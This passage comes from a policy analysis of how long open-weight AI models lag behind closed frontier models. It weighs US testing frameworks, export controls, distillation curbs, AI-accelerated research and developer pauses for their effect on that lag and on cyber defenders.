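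The delay added 14 days to a lag that would otherwise have been 129, an increase of about 11%. Z.ai achieved this modest gain alone and without a law. Clark describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a review of up to 30 days before release. If every developer accepted it, the 129-day lag would have been up to 159 days. Closed models would go through the review too, so defenders would lose some of that gain unless they had access during the review.

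#### The White House's framework

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The order behind it asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A month later the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check exactly which models it covers (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

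The exemption matters little while American open-weight models trail by about six months, since the government has had the chance to test closed models of the same ability. If an American company published weights at the frontier, the exemption would cover the kind of model for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The framework also can't close the larger gap, because the companies that publish the strongest weights are in China and have no reason to volunteer.

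#### A ban that Washington declined

U.S. officials reconsidered their options after Kimi K3 appeared in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, which restricts dealings with foreign companies on national security grounds. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

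Later measures have been milder still. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, officials discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions, and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

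None of this would take GLM-5.3 away from an attacker who already had a copy, and a full ban would not have either. A ban would have stopped law-abiding American companies from hosting the model, so attackers would have had to rent chips elsewhere. The Entity List has a poor record of preventing publication. Z.ai was already on it, under its earlier name Zhipu, when it published GLM-5.3.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is chips. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Chip controls can therefore slow the companies that train new open-weight models, but they do little to stop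 people from running existing ones.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

#### Distillation and decisions to publish

Closed developers are trying to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a feature called preserved thinking in October, which stops users from editing a conversation's history and makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic also isolated its models from one another more strictly. These measures could lengthen the lag without any Chinese company's agreement.

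Curbs on distillation may not lengthen the lag much. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't think distillation can explain away Kimi K3's performance, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. His opinion is more credible because OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of distillation and would gain from blaming it. Even without distillation, open developers could still copy published methods.

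The companies' decisions about whether to publish may matter more. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Stricter licences have no effect on criminals, but a company that wants to earn money from its best model may eventually stop publishing the weights, as Alibaba already has with its strongest models.

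#### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI starts to speed up AI research, the effect on the lag depends on whose research speeds up. If open and closed developers both begin to progress twice as fast, the capability gap between them stays the same, but open developers cover it in half the time. A five-month lag then falls to about two and a half months, and defenders have half as long to respond.

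Now suppose only the leaders speed up, to twice the pace of their followers. The lag for a capability that closed models reach t months after the speed-up is then

L₀ + t,

where L₀ is the lag at the start. After t months the leaders have made 2t months' worth of progress at the old pace, and followers who started L₀ months behind need L₀ + 2t months to get there. With a starting lag of five months, a capability that closed models reach after a year would take open models 17 months to match. This would be the best outcome for denial, but it would also give a few companies an enormous advantage.

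The evidence doesn't yet point clearly to either case. Clark reports Moonshot's claims that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for graphics processors that matched or beat two established tools on the tests it supports, and designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run. Moonshot did not report using either result in K3's own training. But the results suggest that open developers will also have AI capable of skilled engineering, perhaps some months after the leaders.

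Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research. They tested leading AI agents on it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They see fast progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. Writing a faster compiler is a checkable task, and open-weight models already do it well. If the gains stay in checkable tasks, followers should share them fairly quickly.

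#### Pauses by leading laboratories

A pause at the frontier can leave the lag unchanged or shorten it, depending on how open developers make progress. Suppose every closed developer stops improving its models for two months. If open developers mostly copy the leaders, they have nothing new to copy and are delayed by two months too, so the lag stays the same and every later capability reaches attackers two months later than it would have. If open developers progress mainly through their own work, they continue during the pause, and a four-month lag falls to two months.

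Z.ai's progress after Mythos Preview fits the copying explanation better, but Z.ai also chose to train for hacking, and it could have continued that training during a pause. A pause of more than four months would risk letting open-weight models catch up, leaving defenders with no better model than attackers have. Defenders could still benefit if they used the time to install patches.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether developers pause training or only public release. If a company stops training, it postpones the capability for everyone. If it finishes a model and delays only the public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it can give the model to selected defenders while distillers have no public service to learn from. The lag measured between public releases would then be shorter, even though the selected defenders had gained time.

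A pause by one company changes much less, because the closed frontier is the best score of any public model. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI or Google released a better model a few weeks later, open developers would have a new leader to follow.
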